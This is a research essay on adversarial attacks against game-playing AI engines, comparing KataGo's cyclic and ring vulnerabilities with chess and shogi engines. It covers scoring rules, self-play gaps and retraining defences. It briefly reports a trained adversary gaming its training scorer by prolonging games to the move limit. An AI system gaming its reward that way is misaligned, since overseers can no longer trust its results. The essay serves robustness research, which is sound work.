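A fair test would put the same evaluation network into both kinds of search, adjust the thinking time until the two engines were equally strong, and train an adversary against each with the same amount of computation. No such experiment seems to have been published. The existing evidence supports only the claim that alpha-beta search protects against short traps, and leaves open whether it protects against slow ones.

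If the two families of engine make different mistakes, a developer could use one to check the other. An alpha-beta engine could examine each move an MCTS engine selects and reject those that lose by force within its search depth. Against slower traps, the alpha-beta engine would help only if its evaluation misjudged different positions from the MCTS engine's, which is less likely when its developers have trained it on a deep network's estimates.

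## How the rules decide what an error costs

Misjudging a position harms an engine only if it changes the result, and the rules help determine whether it does. In Go, a single capture can turn a huge lead into a loss. A losing player has several ways to draw in chess but very few in shogi. The rules therefore affect both how an adversary can win and what should count as a successful attack.

### Passing and counting in Go

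Go players decide themselves when a game is over. Under the American Go Association's rules (AGA 1991), two passes in a row normally stop play. The players then try to agree which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. If they disagree, play resumes. If they still can't agree and both pass twice in succession, every stone left on the board counts as alive.

Two programs can't negotiate like this, so engines need a fixed procedure. KataGo's rules page (2021) describes one for each common way of counting. Under area scoring, which Tromp-Taylor uses, two passes end the game and the program counts immediately. Under territory scoring, the Japanese method, two clean-up phases follow. Each move in the second phase earns a point, so a player can capture dead stones without losing points for filling in territory.

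The pass attack on KataGo depends on area scoring, because an engine that passes too early gets no further move. Under the association's rules, the adversary would have to dispute the status of its dead stones, and KataGo would get a chance to capture them, though it would still lose if it kept passing.

The Go agent that DeepMind attacked made a similar mistake. According to *Approximate exploitability*, its network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly explored it until the board was nearly full. The value network then rated the position after the pass as a certain win, although the agent had lost on the count. In one case, more search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but the agent still passed because that move had already received so many visits. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win.

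A late capture can also outweigh all earlier play. Under area scoring, each point that changes hands moves the margin by two, because one player loses it and the other gains it. The cyclic adversary finished at least 127.5 points behind in the sample games it lost. If it trails by that much in the games it wins, the capture must transfer at least 64 of the board's 361 points. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting shift in the score as decisive and unrecoverable. The result depends only on who is ahead at the end, so the adversary can be far behind until the capture and still win.

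Draws are normally impossible in Go. The association gives White 7½ points, called komi, to compensate for Black moving first, and the half point prevents a tie. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6½. KataGo's rules treat equal scores as a draw, but scores can be equal only with a whole-number komi. Repetition doesn't help a losing player much, because the association forbids any move that recreates an earlier position with the same player to move.

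### Escaping with a draw in chess

The laws of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), award half a point for a draw and allow one in several situations:

- Stalemate ends the game immediately.
- A dead position, in which neither player could give checkmate by any series of legal moves, also ends it immediately. King and bishop against a lone king is an example.
- A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The fifth occurrence ends the game without a claim.
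- A player can claim a draw after both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 75 such moves the game ends automatically.
- The players can agree to a draw.

A losing chess player can still escape with a draw. Someone who is a queen down can sometimes keep giving check until the same position has occurred three times, then claim a draw. Exchanges also help the defender, because they bring the game closer to a point where the stronger side has too little material left to force checkmate.

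As a result, a chess engine loses only half a point from many errors in winning positions. If it lets its opponent build a fortress, it draws instead of winning, and it would have to make another mistake to lose. In Go, KataGo's mistake with a ring-shaped group turns a win into a loss in one step.

Two of the drawing rules also depend on earlier moves, which the current board doesn't show. NNUE's input lists pieces and their squares but not how often a position has occurred, so other parts of the engine have to track that. The engine can misjudge a position when it reuses a stored search result after a different sequence of moves, because a position that was winning the first time may now be one repetition away from a draw. An adversary could look for such cases, but it would usually gain at most half a point.

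### Fewer escapes in shogi

The European shogi federation's *Shogi official playing rules* (FESA, 2017) don't let players agree to a draw. Unless both players run out of time, the only way to draw is by repetition. The same position must occur four times, with the same player to move and the same pieces in each player's hand.

A player may not force this repetition by giving check on every move, and can lose the game for doing so. This means that perpetual check, which saves many chess players, doesn't work in shogi. All 40 pieces stay in play, on the board or in hand, so neither side can run out of material. Stalemate isn't listed as a draw. After a drawn game, the players immediately start another with the colours reversed, so the draw isn't the final result.

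Attacks in shogi can continue after exchanges because players can drop the pieces they capture. When chess players exchange rooks, both lose an attacking piece, but shogi players each get a rook that they can drop near the enemy king. FESA's rules forbid three kinds of drop: a pawn on a file where the player already has an unpromoted pawn, a piece on a square from which it could never move, and a pawn that gives immediate checkmate. A value network might overrate an attack whose only finishing move is an illegal pawn drop. The engine's search would correct this once it reached that position, since it considers only legal moves.

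Another rule deals with impasse, where both kings have reached enemy territory and neither side has a realistic chance of checkmate. A player can then declare a win on points. Their king must be out of check and within the three ranks farthest from their own side, along with at least ten of their other pieces. Rooks and bishops are worth five points each, all other pieces except the kings are worth one, and only pieces in those three ranks or in hand count. The player who moved first needs 28 points and the opponent needs 27. A full set is worth 54 points, so both players can't qualify at once. A player who declares without meeting every condition loses.

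This is the part of shogi that most resembles the end of a Go game, because a count decides the result. An adversary might march its king up the board and collect points while the engine still evaluates that king as exposed. But the count is simple arithmetic, so unless the engine's rules code is faulty, its search will recognise any valid declaration it reaches. The adversary would therefore have to make its king safe before the declaration comes within reach of the engine's search.

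| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the game is won | Higher count after both players pass | Checkmate | Checkmate, or a declared win on points |
| Repetition | Usually forbidden | Draw on a claim at the third occurrence | Draw at the fourth, but not by constant checks |
| Other draws | None with a half-point komi | Stalemate, dead position, 50 moves, agreement | None, unless both players run out of time |
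| Captured pieces | Leave the board | Leave the board | Change sides |
| Board | 361 points | 64 squares | 81 squares |

### Scoring an adversary that mostly draws

Suppose an adversary plays a chess engine with alternating colours, wins 10 percent of the games, draws 60 percent and loses 30 percent. Its score is 0.10 + 0.60 × ½ = 0.40. The Elo formula converts an average score *s* into a rating difference:

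$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For *s* = 0.40 this gives about −70, so the adversary performs like a player 70 points weaker than its victim. By this measure, a score of ½ or less sets no useful lower bound on exploitability, so even an adversary that drew every game would not show that its victim is exploitable.

Yet a score of 0.40 against the engine would be very surprising if amateurs could beat the adversary. If the adversary's results against other opponents put it 2,000 Elo points below the engine, it should score about one point in 100,000 games against the engine, but a score of 0.40 would mean 40,000 points. That would be the same kind of loop as in the KataGo attack, even though the adversary lost more games to the engine than it won.

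The same results would look worse for the adversary under FESA's rules. If the players replay every draw until someone wins, and the percentages stay the same in each new game, only wins and losses affect the result. The adversary then wins 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25 percent, of its encounters, which corresponds to about 190 Elo points below the victim. Computer shogi championships instead count a draw as half a point, so researchers testing a shogi engine should report wins, draws and losses separately.

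A high win rate is too strict a test of an attack in chess. Researchers could instead rate the adversary against a range of ordinary opponents, then compare its score against the victim with the score its rating predicts. An adversary that regularly drew with Stockfish but lost to club players would have found a weakness, even if it never won a game.

Researchers could also start games from positions in which the engine has a proven win. The value of the game for the adversary is 0 in these positions, so its average score is a lower bound on the engine's exploitability from them, apart from sampling error. If the adversary draws 30 of 100 such games and loses the rest, it averages 0.15 points per game, and the engine's exploitability is at least about 0.15. This doesn't show whether the adversary could reach those positions from the start of a game.

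For positions with at most seven pieces, precomputed tables that account for the fifty-move rule supply the proof, but the engine must not consult them during the test. Positions with more pieces usually have no such proof. The test also needs a control, an ordinary player of the adversary's general strength who plays from the same positions. If that player saves just as many games, the engine is bad at winning those positions, but the adversary hasn't learned anything special.

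### How often the top engines draw

In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless by 59 points to 41 but lost 23 games. Reckless's other 18 points must have come from 36 draws, so 36 percent of the games were drawn. The organisers choose openings that give one side an advantage, and each engine plays both sides. The engines would probably draw far more often from the normal starting position, which fits the common view that perfect chess is a draw.

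The draw rate in computer shogi is lower but has risen. Takizawa counts 14 draws in the 140 final-round games of the five championships up to 2024, compared with only one in the five up to 2017. Games have also become longer, averaging around 140 moves in finals up to 2017 and between 175 and 190 since then.

Stronger programs seem to draw more often. In Takizawa's results for 2024, one of 112 games was a draw in the first preliminary round, where the weakest entrants play, compared with 18 of 126 in the second round and three of 28 in the final. The final had too few games to show whether the draw rate falls again among the strongest programs. In the 2026 final, the reported first-player score of 83.9 percent works out to 23.5 points from 28 games, so at least one game was a draw.

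A chess adversary can therefore earn a respectable score by learning to reach drawn positions, without ever outplaying the engine. Draws could make training easier by giving the adversary something to learn from before its first win. But it could also learn to play for safe draws and never find a winning trap. Researchers could counter this by rewarding draws early in training and reducing that reward later.

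In shogi, much as in Go, an adversary usually has to win to score. Its win rate is therefore easier to interpret than in chess, but it would have fewer partial successes to learn from.

### Local and board-wide danger

A chess or shogi engine can be winning everywhere else and still lose because of a few pieces near its king. Go has nothing as valuable as a king. If KataGo is 100 points ahead and loses a small group, it still wins. An adversary that far behind has to capture a very large group, which takes many moves to surround.

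A small trap near a king can decide the game, but small traps tend to play out in a few moves, and search is best at catching short traps.

How much an error matters also depends on whether the leader can end the game. A player who is far ahead in chess or shogi can usually force checkmate, while one who is far ahead in Go can only extend the lead for as long as the opponent keeps playing. The cyclic adversary depends on being able to play on, because it is losing for a long time before its trap is ready. A chess adversary that gave away as much would normally be checkmated first, unless locked pawns kept the engine out.

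Go stones also stay where they are unless the opponent captures them, so the cyclic adversary can still use its "dead" stones later. Chess pieces move or are exchanged, and only blocked pawns stay in place as reliably. In shogi, a piece in hand also keeps a threat available, but it has no fixed location, so an engine has to consider drops all over the board, even though the usual target is a single king.

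These arguments concern what an adversary can do with an error, but distance may affect whether the network makes one. If each layer passes information only one square, crossing a chessboard takes at least 7 layers, a shogi board 8 and a full-sized Go board 18. Following a winding group of stones can take many more. This could make large Go groups harder to evaluate, but KataGo's network has plenty of layers, and the vision transformer that was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks isn't limited to passing information between neighbouring points.

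Changes in one part of a Go board can disturb a network's judgement in another. In one example, Lan and colleagues added two meaningless stones that did not affect the fight over a large group, and KataGo failed to kill the group. One stone was on the top edge, and the other was on the bottom edge, ten columns away from the correct move.

Lan and colleagues also attacked a program that plays NoGo, a game with Go stones in which capturing is illegal and a player without a legal move loses. They found positions that fooled the program in half of the cases they tried. NoGo has no territory to count, so Go's scoring can't be the only reason such networks misjudge positions. But the result doesn't show that a chess network would make similar mistakes.

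Board size seems to matter for the ring attack, since the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. It failed on the 9-by-9 board, which has as many points as a shogi board has squares. This is at most suggestive for shogi, because moving pieces, unlike stones, can create long-range threats on a small board.

Longer games might give an adversary more time to prepare, but the extra time helps only if the adversary can survive that long. Shiba and Noda's estimates of the size of a complete search imply average games of about 80 moves in chess, 115 in shogi and 150 in Go, counting each side's moves separately.

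### Is shogi closer to Go or to chess?

Go's rules give an attacker two large opportunities. An engine can misjudge the final count, or it can miss a slow threat to a group large enough to decide the game. Chess has no count, and missing a slow threat there often loses only half a point.

Shogi has features of both Go and chess. It is most like chess in ordinary play, where the king is the target and the player who is ahead can end the game by checkmate. An adversary that copied the cyclic attack by playing badly for a hundred moves would give its opponent many pieces to drop, and would probably be checkmated sooner than in chess.

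On the other hand, a losing shogi player can almost never get a draw, so an engine that throws away a win will probably lose the game rather than draw it, as in Go. Once a king has entered enemy territory, the leader may also be unable to finish the game quickly. An adversary might then have time for a slow plan, with a count at the end deciding the result.

It is an open question whether shogi's similarity to chess or to Go matters more. The answer may depend on how often an adversary can get its king across the board while the engine tries to checkmate it. If that almost never works, the impasse rule is irrelevant and shogi is effectively a sharper version of chess. If an adversary can do it regularly, the rule could give shogi a weakness more like Go's.

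To separate the two, researchers could train one adversary against dlshogi under the normal rules and another with the impasse declaration switched off, using the same amount of computation. If only the first adversary succeeded, the count would be essential to the attack. If both succeeded, researchers could give dlshogi more search at the last point where it could still have saved each game. Losses that disappeared with a little more search would point to the tactical errors typical of chess, while losses that persisted would suggest a blind spot more like KataGo's for rings.

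## How self-play leaves gaps, and whether retraining closes them

An adversary can exploit only the errors that training leaves in an engine. KataGo played tens of millions of games against itself and still misjudged rings of stones. If self-play tends to leave such gaps, Leela Chess Zero and dlshogi probably have some too. How much they matter depends partly on whether developers can close a gap once someone finds it, which Go researchers have tested several times.

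### Learning from every past opponent or only the latest

Much of self-play's good theoretical reputation comes from a procedure called fictitious play. Players join a pool one at a time, and each new player is the best response to the average of those already in it. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

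Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Suppose the first player always plays rock. The second plays paper. The third faces an average of half rock and half paper, and does best with paper again. For the fourth, paper and scissors are equally good, and if ties go to the newer choice, it plays scissors. After that the players come in runs of three: three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. Once *n* players have joined, the best response to their average has an expected score of

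$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

The average's exploitability is therefore 0.05 after ten players and 0.0005 after a thousand.

Now suppose each player responds only to the one before it. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and then rock returns. Every player wins all its games against its predecessor, so a developer who compared each player only with the previous one would think they were steadily improving. But the fourth player is identical to the first, and exploitability stays at its maximum of ½.

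Real self-play falls between the two. KataGo trains on a sliding window of its most recent positions. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the network that lost to the original cyclic attack had trained on 2.9 billion positions in total, and the window then held about 68 million, or 2.3 percent. Each network also mostly plays against itself, so a new network doesn't have to beat the old ones.

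Self-play can fail in two ways. A network can lose its ability to counter an old strategy once that strategy disappears from its games, as in rock-paper-scissors, or a strategy may never appear in its games at all. Fictitious play rules out the second failure by assuming that each new player is an exact best response to the pool of earlier players. Some new player would eventually have used the ring attack, and later ones would have had to counter it. Self-play instead makes small changes to a player that is already good. The ring attack begins with a hundred moves of bad Go, so a small change towards it would presumably just make the network lose more games.

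KataGo's trouble with rings looks like the second kind of failure, since rings are so rare in its self-play. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on defences, KataGo's developer David Wu added that ring fights have an enormous number of variations. He expects that the missing data leaves many separate flaws, and that an adversary finds one or two more or less by accident and then stops searching.

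The same could happen in chess or shogi with any type of position that sound play avoids and ordinary training positions don't prepare a network for. Locked pawn structures and kings deep in enemy territory are candidates. The inference is weak, though, because nobody seems to have published counts of how often such positions occur in Leela's or dlshogi's training games. A chess network may also generalise better to such positions than KataGo's did to rings.

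### Do loops disappear among strong players?

One influential theory makes the ring attack look surprising. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity among players at that level. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because it contains many styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. The top is narrow again because skill matters more than style among the strongest players.

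"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go can have a huge number of strategies at middle levels of skill that beat one another in loops. Each player could fill 180 points on its own half of the board in any order, and that order could carry about 1,000 bits of information while the result is still open. Each of 2^1000 players could use this to announce an identity number, then win or resign according to a list they all know. The list can contain any results, including a loop in which player 2 beats player 1, player 3 beats player 2, and so on, with player 1 beating the last. Nobody would play Go this way, but the construction shows that the rules allow extremely long loops.

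The evidence that the top is narrow comes from experiments. For each of several games, the researchers created about 1,000 players from alpha-beta and MCTS programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They had the players compete against each other and found the mixture of players that no single player in the sample could exploit. They then removed the players in that mixture and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top. The Go experiment used only a 3 by 3 board.

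The simplest version of the theory divides a game's players into layers, and every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Players who beat each other in a loop must share a layer, because otherwise one of them would lose to a player from a lower layer. KataGo beats human amateurs, some of whom beat the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo, so all three would belong to the same layer.

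Czarnecki and colleagues don't claim that real games divide so neatly. They also mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, and suggest that loops may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. A player close to perfect play could not lose 97 percent of its games to anyone, so the ring attack shows that KataGo is much further from the top than its results against ordinary opponents suggest. This result doesn't refute their theory but makes it less useful for predicting which engines are safe, since a high rating doesn't establish that an engine has reached the narrow part.

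The evidence from chess, though limited, fits the spinning top. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion human games from two online servers to compare results across ratings, counting three-way loops and measuring groups as Czarnecki and colleagues did. Non-transitivity peaked at roughly the most common ratings, between 1300 and 1700, and declined above them. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of shogi.

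These results predict that strong chess players, and perhaps strong engines, seldom form loops. They are poor evidence about trained adversaries, because no player in the data spent a million games learning to beat one fixed opponent. A survey of ordinary Go games could well have found few loops among strong players too, even though KataGo was already vulnerable.

Ratings don't reveal the problem either. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes chess, shogi and Go as games that people consider mostly transitive, but shows that Elo can rank players wrongly even when there are no loops in who beats whom. Suppose A wins 55 percent of its games against both B and C, while B wins 95 percent against C. Elo rates B above A because B has the better total, even though A beats both opponents more often than not. A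 single number is even less adequate when there are loops, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among both Go programs and human chess players.

KataGo's public training site bases its ratings on about 2.1 million games, and includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But they are all KataGo networks, so a weakness they share doesn't affect the ratings if none of them can exploit it.

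### What chess and shogi engines learn from

Leela learns from self-play much as KataGo does, so the Go results apply to it most directly. NNUE engines in chess and shogi can instead train on positions from one source and a deep network's evaluations of them.

Mixing sources of positions should help somewhat. Games between two different engines contain openings and plans that neither engine would choose against itself. However, strong engines all avoid obviously bad moves, so their games rarely reach positions that arise after a hundred such moves.

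KataGo's training also suggests that general variety isn't enough. It included handicap games, different values of komi, several board sizes and rulesets, and games that branched off from earlier ones. The forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* quotes the release notes of version 1.8.2, which fixed a problem that the developers believed was limiting the diversity of self-play. The June 2022 network that lost to the cyclic adversary came after that release. Weaker or stranger opponents might have supplied the missing positions, but more variety of the same kind probably would not have.

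The labels matter as much as the positions. Adding fortresses to Stockfish's training data would not help if the Leela network that labels them also gives them the wrong evaluation. Game results are more reliable labels, but only if the players find the right plan. If a fortress can be broken but neither side finds the winning plan, the game ends in a draw and the label is wrong.

Exact answers avoid this problem where they exist. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) measures how far KataGo falls short of perfect play on Go endgame puzzles that a solver can work out completely. Chess has exact tables for positions with up to seven pieces, but a middlegame with locked pawns, where a slow attack seems most likely to work, has too many pieces for them.

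### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. That would be roughly 46 games a day at the training run's recent rate of about 57,000. He later added other ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

The repair worked against the original attack. By May 2023, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 percent) against the original adversary even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions. But when Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against the repaired network, the adversary won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

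Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks with adversaries that continued from this one.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Additional training for the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% | No figure |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | No figure |
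| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% |

The rise from 47 to 75 percent doesn't show that KataGo became easier to exploit, because the later adversaries had a head start and the researchers had improved their training settings. But nothing suggests that the repairs were close to succeeding. The last adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped, and it had needed less than a third as much additional training as the previous one.

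Each repair worked against the attacks it targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to KataGo's training data. By May, the adversary that had won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits was winning 3 percent. The next adversary succeeded by getting KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. At 65,536 visits, it even beat the December network in 35 percent of games, compared with 27 percent for the adversary trained against that network.

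A person would see all these attacks as the same trick. In each, the defender can capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do this virtually every time. KataGo's network seems to learn particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

In chess or shogi, adding positions to the training data would therefore probably stop a known exploit with little effort, but might not stop variations of it. The number of variations could differ between games. Wu lists many ways ring fights can vary, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and whether the group inside is alive. A chess exploit that depended on one pawn structure might have few enough versions for developers to cover them all, but one that worked in any locked position would be harder to fix.

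### A gift of two stones

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that didn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues took an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it against this network. The retrained adversary won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits.

This adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Normally, a player who loses two stones this way can immediately capture one back. Here that recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which a rule called positional superko forbids, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

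KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He thinks the network generalises too far. The shape occurs fairly often in normal games, where the gift is harmless and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the result. Training therefore does little to teach the network the one sequence in which that choice matters. Older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the flaw was probably not new.

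Search corrects this error much more easily than errors involving rings, because only two or three moves separate the mistake from its consequences. Retraining also worked, and the May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to this adversary at 512 visits.

Chess and shogi also have rules that seldom matter and depend on the history of the game, such as the fifty-move rule in chess and the ban in shogi on repeating a position by constant checks. The Go result makes it more likely that networks misjudge the rare positions in which these rules decide the game. It is weaker evidence that an adversary could exploit these misjudgments, because an engine's search applies the rules exactly and easily finds a repetition only a few moves away. The fifty-move rule is the better candidate for an attack because it can take effect far beyond the search horizon, but the victim would usually lose only half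 a point.

During the training run, the adversary eventually learned to prolong games until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. Counting these games as losses reduced their share from 59 to 22 percent. The researchers stopped the behavior only by penalizing such games more than the heaviest ordinary defeat. A chess adversary could likewise learn to prolong games by shuffling its pieces if the training program stopped long games early and scored them as draws.

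### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs depended on someone finding each new attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both finding attacks and repairing them. They started with the 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary, and trained the victim until it stopped improving against the adversary. About 18 percent of the victim's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play. Then they trained the adversary against the improved victim. They ran this cycle nine times.

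In each round the victim quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely won all of them. These defences didn't protect it against the next attack, but it kept them in later rounds, so the two sides weren't cycling through the same strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. Tseng and colleagues think the victim kept its old defences because its training window was large enough to hold games from every previous round, much as fictitious play keeps every past opponent in the pool.

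The ninth adversary beat the final victim in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims. These won 81 and 91 percent of their games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. Iterated training therefore made KataGo harder to attack when it searched deeply, but did not make it safe.

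All of these adversaries used rings. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which one adversary gets the victim to build several "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that an opponent normally can't separate. By move 102 the joints are part of a large ring. The adversary later threatens to cut one joint. The victim could escape by capturing any of several adversary stones, but it protects the joint instead and loses the whole ring.

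The ninth adversary beat the victims from rounds five, six and eight, even when they used far more than 16 visits. Those victims had looked more robust than the others because the adversaries trained against them did poorly once the victim used 16 visits or more. Training had probably got stuck refining an attack that only partly worked. A developer who stopped after round six could easily have concluded that the victim was robust when the attack was weak. Likewise, the failed attack on DeepMind's chess program is not enough to show that the program is robust.

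Most of the compute went into finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. A chess developer would at first put an even larger share into finding attacks, because the method can't begin until someone has an adversary that wins.

The final victim was also weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network it came from beat it in 66 percent of games when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Developers of chess and shogi engines compete on their engines' results against other engines, so they would have little reason to accept such a loss to prevent an attack that nobody has demonstrated.

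### Changing the type of network

The open-source Go engines that lost to cyclic attacks used convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably did too. To test whether convolutional networks were the cause, Tseng and colleagues built the vision transformer mentioned earlier and trained it only on its own games, so it could not have copied the error from a convolutional network.

With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes the program as just short of superhuman. At 65,536 visits, the program still lost 78 percent of its games to a cyclic adversary. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the program, won 2.5 percent of their games at 512 visits.

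Having ruled out convolution as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one, because a network is unlikely to explore much when its opponent has the same strength and habits. This fits Wu's account of missing data, but the experiment didn't test the role of self-play, and Tseng and colleagues allow that deep learning in general could be the cause. The transformer had also received only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 21,000 for the 2022 KataGo network. A much deeper or better-trained transformer might do better.

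KataGo has since adopted transformers. Its training site announced the first official version to support them in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. The site describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, although the developers said in September that training problems were probably still holding them back. There don't seem to be any published attacks on these networks. The earlier experiment is a reason not to assume they are safe, but they are far stronger than the transformer Tseng and colleagues trained, and may have learned from the ring positions added to training over the years.

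Leela made the same change earlier, according to *Lc0 Blog Post*. The Go experiment suggests that this change alone would not remove a blind spot caused by missing training data. But researchers have not yet shown that Leela has a blind spot comparable to KataGo's, and it may never have had one.

### More varied self-play

Wu could choose useful starting positions because he knew what the attack looked like. A method that works without this knowledge would be more valuable in chess and shogi, where no attack is known.

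Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, propose a training method called Go-Exploit. AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the opening position and deliberately randomizes its moves only near the beginning, so it sees a narrow range of later positions. Go-Exploit starts many of its games from an archive of positions. One version archives positions from earlier games, and another adds positions that the search considered but that were never played.

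In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training and beat it in direct play. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, which was also trained from varied starting positions, using months of games, is much stronger on that board than the main networks. But these results concern ordinary strength, and neither project trained an adversary to test whether its program had become harder to exploit.

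Both versions of Go-Exploit would probably miss something like the ring attack. The archive contains only positions reached in the engine's own games or searches, and a competent engine seldom plays or searches a hundred bad moves in a row. Even if a ring entered the archive, one side would still have to play well enough from there to find the capture. The version that stores searched positions seems more promising for chess, because the search covers many sacrifices and strange exchanges that the engine then rejects. It could add locked positions to the training data long before anyone identified them as a weakness.

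In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind tried to vary the players as well. They trained a single AlphaZero network to play chess as a team of players with different styles, with an extra input that selects the player. The team solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero, including some of Penrose's locked positions. Its players also specialised in different openings, which gave the team a 50-point Elo advantage over AlphaZero, or an expected score of about 57 percent.

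This is the most direct evidence that diversity can help with the kinds of chess positions that engines misjudge. Diversity has two limits as a defence. First, a team may need only one player to find the answer to a puzzle, but in a game it must also choose which player's move to use. Second, diversity helps only if the players make different mistakes. In Go, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer were all trained separately, yet cyclic attacks worked on all of them. A team of networks trained by the same method could also share blind spots, even if they play different openings.

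DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, went further by training some players specifically to exploit the others. These exploiters take the place of the exact best response used in fictitious play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that similar methods might discover attacks like the cyclic one and train them away. Doing this in chess and shogi would take a lot of computation, because each exploiter would face the same shortage of wins that stopped DeepMind's chess adversary.

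They also suggest updating the victim while the attacker is still learning, so that the attacker has no fixed target. This would suit an engine that runs on a company's server. It would give less protection to Stockfish, KataGo or YaneuraOu, because anyone can download a version and train against it for as long as they like.

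## Weaknesses that human players found in chess and shogi engines

People were exploiting chess and shogi engines by hand long before anyone trained an adversary. They couldn't play a million games against an engine, so they relied on trial and error and on guesses about what its programmer had overlooked. The cases described here date from 2004 to 2015 and have quite different causes. Only one, the use of locked positions in chess, looks much like the cyclic attack on KataGo.

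### Locked positions in chess

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, in a game where each side had three minutes for all its moves. Copeland writes in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns and gain space until the pawns blocked the board. He then gave up both his rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was well ahead in material but could not get past the blocked pawns.

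The game was heading for a draw under the fifty-move rule. Rybka made a serious mistake by playing a pawn break, the only way to avoid the draw. Later, very short of time, it missed a chance to set up a fortress. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens and checkmated Rybka after 271 moves.

Engines probably play the pawn break because they score a draw as zero. As long as the fifty-move limit lies beyond the search, an engine can shuffle its pieces and still evaluate itself as, say, two pawns ahead. Once the limit comes within the search, every line of waiting moves ends in a draw and scores zero. A pawn move restarts the count. Even if the move loses a pawn, the engine still evaluates itself as one pawn ahead, which is better than zero, so it plays the move. In a locked position that advantage may not exist, and the pawn move can open lines for the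 opponent.

Rybka lost this game instead of getting the usual draw. It overrated space and material, which seems to have led it first to let the position lock and then to reject the draw.

A game that the chess blogger Mackenzie played against Fritz 7 in 2004 shows the same behaviour less dramatically. He had weakened the engine to a rating of 2400 and, playing Black, had blundered away two rooks for two minor pieces. A human playing White would have advanced the queenside pawns and opened a file for the rooks. Fritz instead exchanged its bishop for a knight on e4, which gave Black's other knight a strong square on d5. When Fritz finally advanced a pawn to a4, Mackenzie blocked it with a pawn on a5. Fritz then played its kingside pawn moves in the wrong order and lost its last chance to open a file there.

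By move 45 the position was completely blocked. Fritz made 49 aimless moves, then advanced a pawn on move 94. It made 48 more aimless moves, then advanced another pawn on move 142. These pawn moves did not harm its position, and the game ended in a draw on move 192. Mackenzie thought he would have had no hope against a human from the same position.

He later gave a position from move 136 to a newer version, Fritz 9, at full strength. It evaluated White as 2.6 pawns ahead, and 15 minutes of analysis didn't change the figure. This suggests an evaluation error that a moderate amount of extra search doesn't correct, but Mackenzie found several ways for White to try to break the blockade and wasn't certain that the position was a draw.

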